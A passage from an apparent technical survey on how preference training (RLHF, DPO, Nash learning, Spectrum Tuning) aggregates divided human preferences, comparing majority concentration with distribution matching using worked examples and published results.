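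Without such records, Halpern and colleagues replace the single reward with several weighted rewards. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the rewards that favor one response equals the share of people who prefer it. For the two blocs, two rewards with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 suffice. A developer can train a policy on each reward, with a low β so that one policy always answers A and the other C, and pick between them at random by weight. This reproduces the first-choice shares of 51, 0 and 49 percent exactly. But rewards for all six rankings, weighted as in the other population, would be just as well calibrated. The method can therefore predict pairwise preferences where no single Bradley–Terry reward can, but it does not guarantee that the policies match people's first choices.

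Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of rewards needed for a mean squared error of ε grows at most in proportion to 1/ε. Finding a perfectly calibrated set of rewards is NP-hard even when the exact preference shares are known for every pair, so they add rewards one at a time, training each on the remaining error. The resulting sets had lower error than the best possible single reward. This is a weak baseline because, under their definition, a single reward predicts unanimity on every pair.

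### How a pooled reward ranks answers

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) addresses whose preferences a single reward follows when it can't represent a divided population. It shows that if every response has its own adjustable reward and annotators compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their *Borda score*, the probability of beating a randomly chosen alternative.

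*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reproduces a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that rewards rank responses in the same order as their actual average win rates. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero makes each response's predicted average win rate equal to its actual one. A higher reward means a higher predicted rate, and therefore a higher actual rate.

The Borda winner may not be the majority's favorite. Suppose 55 percent of people rank A over B over C and 45 percent rank B over C over A. A beats each of the others by 55 to 45, for a Borda score of 0.55. B loses to A but beats C every time, for a score of 0.725. The fitted rewards predict that only 37 percent of people prefer A to B, when 55 percent do. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the target distribution gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.33, 0.55 and 0.12, and lowering β moves it toward always answering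 B. The claim that preference training favors the majority, which Slocum and colleagues make among others, therefore holds for two answers but not always for three.

In this example, C is a worse version of B, and without C, A would have the higher reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this a clone effect, in which adding similar options changes the winner. *Differential Voting* (2026) adds that the Bradley–Terry loss follows the majority on any single pair, and that the Borda ranking results from pooling.

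When each response has its own reward, the fit at least never reverses a preference between two responses that everyone shares. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a proof by Ge and colleagues that even this guarantee can fail when the reward must be a linear function of the response's features.

### Whether a model should match people

Xiao and colleagues want models to match the split in human preferences because people increasingly use models to make decisions. In their example, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. Slocum and colleagues worry that a model that nearly always gives the most popular answer to a political question will reinforce the dominant view.

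A model could serve the restaurant just as well by stating the split in one answer. On factual questions, a model that matched people's beliefs would repeat a common misconception as often as people do. Xiao and colleagues call for matching only on questions with no single correct answer.

One argument for concentration is that someone who asks once gets only one answer, and the most popular answer is the most likely to be their favorite. In the running example, a model that always answers A gives a randomly chosen person their favorite 60 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for a model that answers in the proportions 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. For the two blocs, however, always answering A gains only one percentage point over matching, and 49 percent of people never get the answer they want.

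The case for matching also depends on why people disagree. Slocum and colleagues cite a 37 percent disagreement rate between raters in Anthropic's HH dataset. Raters would disagree at about the same rate if they all had the same taste but a quarter of their judgments were mistakes. Favoring the majority would then remove errors that matching would reproduce.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, aim instead for the highest average utility across users. They assume that each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of a choice are k times the difference in utility. In an example with k = 5, 60 percent of users value A at 0.4 and B at 0, and the rest value B at 1 and A at 0. A wins 53 percent of comparisons, because users with a strong preference choose their favorite only slightly more reliably than users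 with a moderate one. But B has the higher average utility, 0.40 against 0.24 for A. Always answering A achieves 60 percent of the highest possible average utility, and answering A 53 percent of the time and B 47 percent achieves 79 percent.

A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the worst possible population. Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below about k/2. *Nash learning*, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in direct comparisons, reaches this bound. When the KL divergence from the reference is limited, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with k, or be unbounded if developers choose the two responses in a pair jointly. These worst-case results don't show how much utility actual models lose.

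Nash learning doesn't produce preference matching either. With the two blocs and no KL limit, A beats both alternatives, so the policy always answers A. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that no smooth function of the preference probabilities makes this kind of training match preferences exactly.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) argue in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that a narrow default can be a useful fallback when the model knows nothing about the user, provided that the user's context can override it. For example, an assistant may suggest a recipe with meat, but should switch when it learns that the user is vegan.

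For prompts where the default itself should be varied, they let the developer specify a distribution q over perspectives and add a penalty of strength κ for departing from it. The optimum keeps RLHF's distribution within each perspective and sets the perspectives' shares in proportion to

p_RLHF^(1−a) q^a, where a = κ/(κ + β).

In the earlier example of an 80-to-20 preference at β = 0.1, RLHF's odds are about a million to one. If q is also 80 to 20, the odds fall to 2,048 to 1 with κ = 0.1 and to 14 to 1 with κ = 0.9. Because q applies to perspectives, the number of ways to phrase each one no longer affects its share. But the developer has to choose q and needs a way to classify answers. Dierking and colleagues use a language model as the classifier and apply the penalty to the pooled answers to many prompts, so the model doesn't have to change its stance each time someone repeats a question.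 In a preliminary test, this moved the distribution of stances closer to q.

### How training changes the spread of opinions

Published chat models are usually further from the distribution of people's answers than the pretrained models they come from. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on seven datasets, mostly of human responses, by measuring the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities for the possible answers and the actual shares. The table shows two of the datasets, GlobalOQA (international survey questions) and Habermas (opinions on political issues).

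| Dataset and model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOQA, Gemma-3-12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| GlobalOQA, Qwen3-14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| GlobalOQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Habermas, Gemma-3-12B | 0.147 | 0.436 | 0.149 |
| Habermas, Qwen3-14B | 0.127 | 0.434 | 0.123 |
| Habermas, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.155 | 0.242 | 0.151 |

The instruction-tuned model was further from the target in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on a task about random draws from an urn, which involves no human opinions. Instruction tuning combines several stages, so these figures don't isolate the effect of preference training.

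Spectrum Tuning uses ordinary supervised learning instead of preference comparisons. It trains a pretrained model on part of a collection of more than 90 tasks, many built from individual people's answers, and tests it on the rest. This amounts to a forward KL fit to the distribution of the answers, so where the data record what people chose, it aims directly at first-choice matching. The resulting models matched or improved on the pretrained ones in 20 of 21 comparisons, but were generally worse than instruction-tuned models on standard capability tests. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the best single chat answer and matching a distribution may conflict so much that developers need separate models.

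In *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human responses, instruction tuning helped on questions where most people agreed and hurt where opinion was widely spread. A model that puts most of its probability on a few answers is a good approximation of a population that largely agrees. The effect changed from helpful to harmful at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, roughly that of a 60, 30 and 10 percent split.

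Models' answers often become less varied as they improve. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that fully trained models gave less diverse outputs than base models, on average over 15 tasks. In the same models, judged win rates on news summaries rose from 26–48 percent to 83–95 percent. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) also found that answers became more alike as reward rose.

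Slocum and colleagues' experiments with SPL show the same trade-off within one method. On hard school mathematics problems, raising ω/β from 1 to 1.1 increased the chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts from 48.8 to 58.3 percent. On medium problems, the same change lowered the chance from 85.3 to 81.1 percent. They also collected 32 answers to each of 60 political statements and found a wider spread of stances at ω/β = 2 than under DPO. They didn't compare that spread with any population's, so the test doesn't show whether the wider spread is a better match.

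Dierking and colleagues isolated the effect of one-sided training. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism, and trained models to favor one end. With supervised training, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. For DPO and RLHF, every preference label in the main runs favored the same side, so a model that matches the target distribution will also concentrate on that side by default.

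The models also became worse at taking the other side when told to, and more so with a weaker penalty for departing from the reference. The target for the original questions doesn't explain this loss, since a question with an added instruction is a different prompt. In most failures, the model could no longer identify which answer fit the requested view. By the end of supervised training, Llama-3.1 chose the trained side on almost every question, whichever side the prompt asked for. After brief training on identifying the matching answers, it could follow instructions to take either side on more than 90 percent of questions, up from nearly zero, and its default was mostly unchanged.
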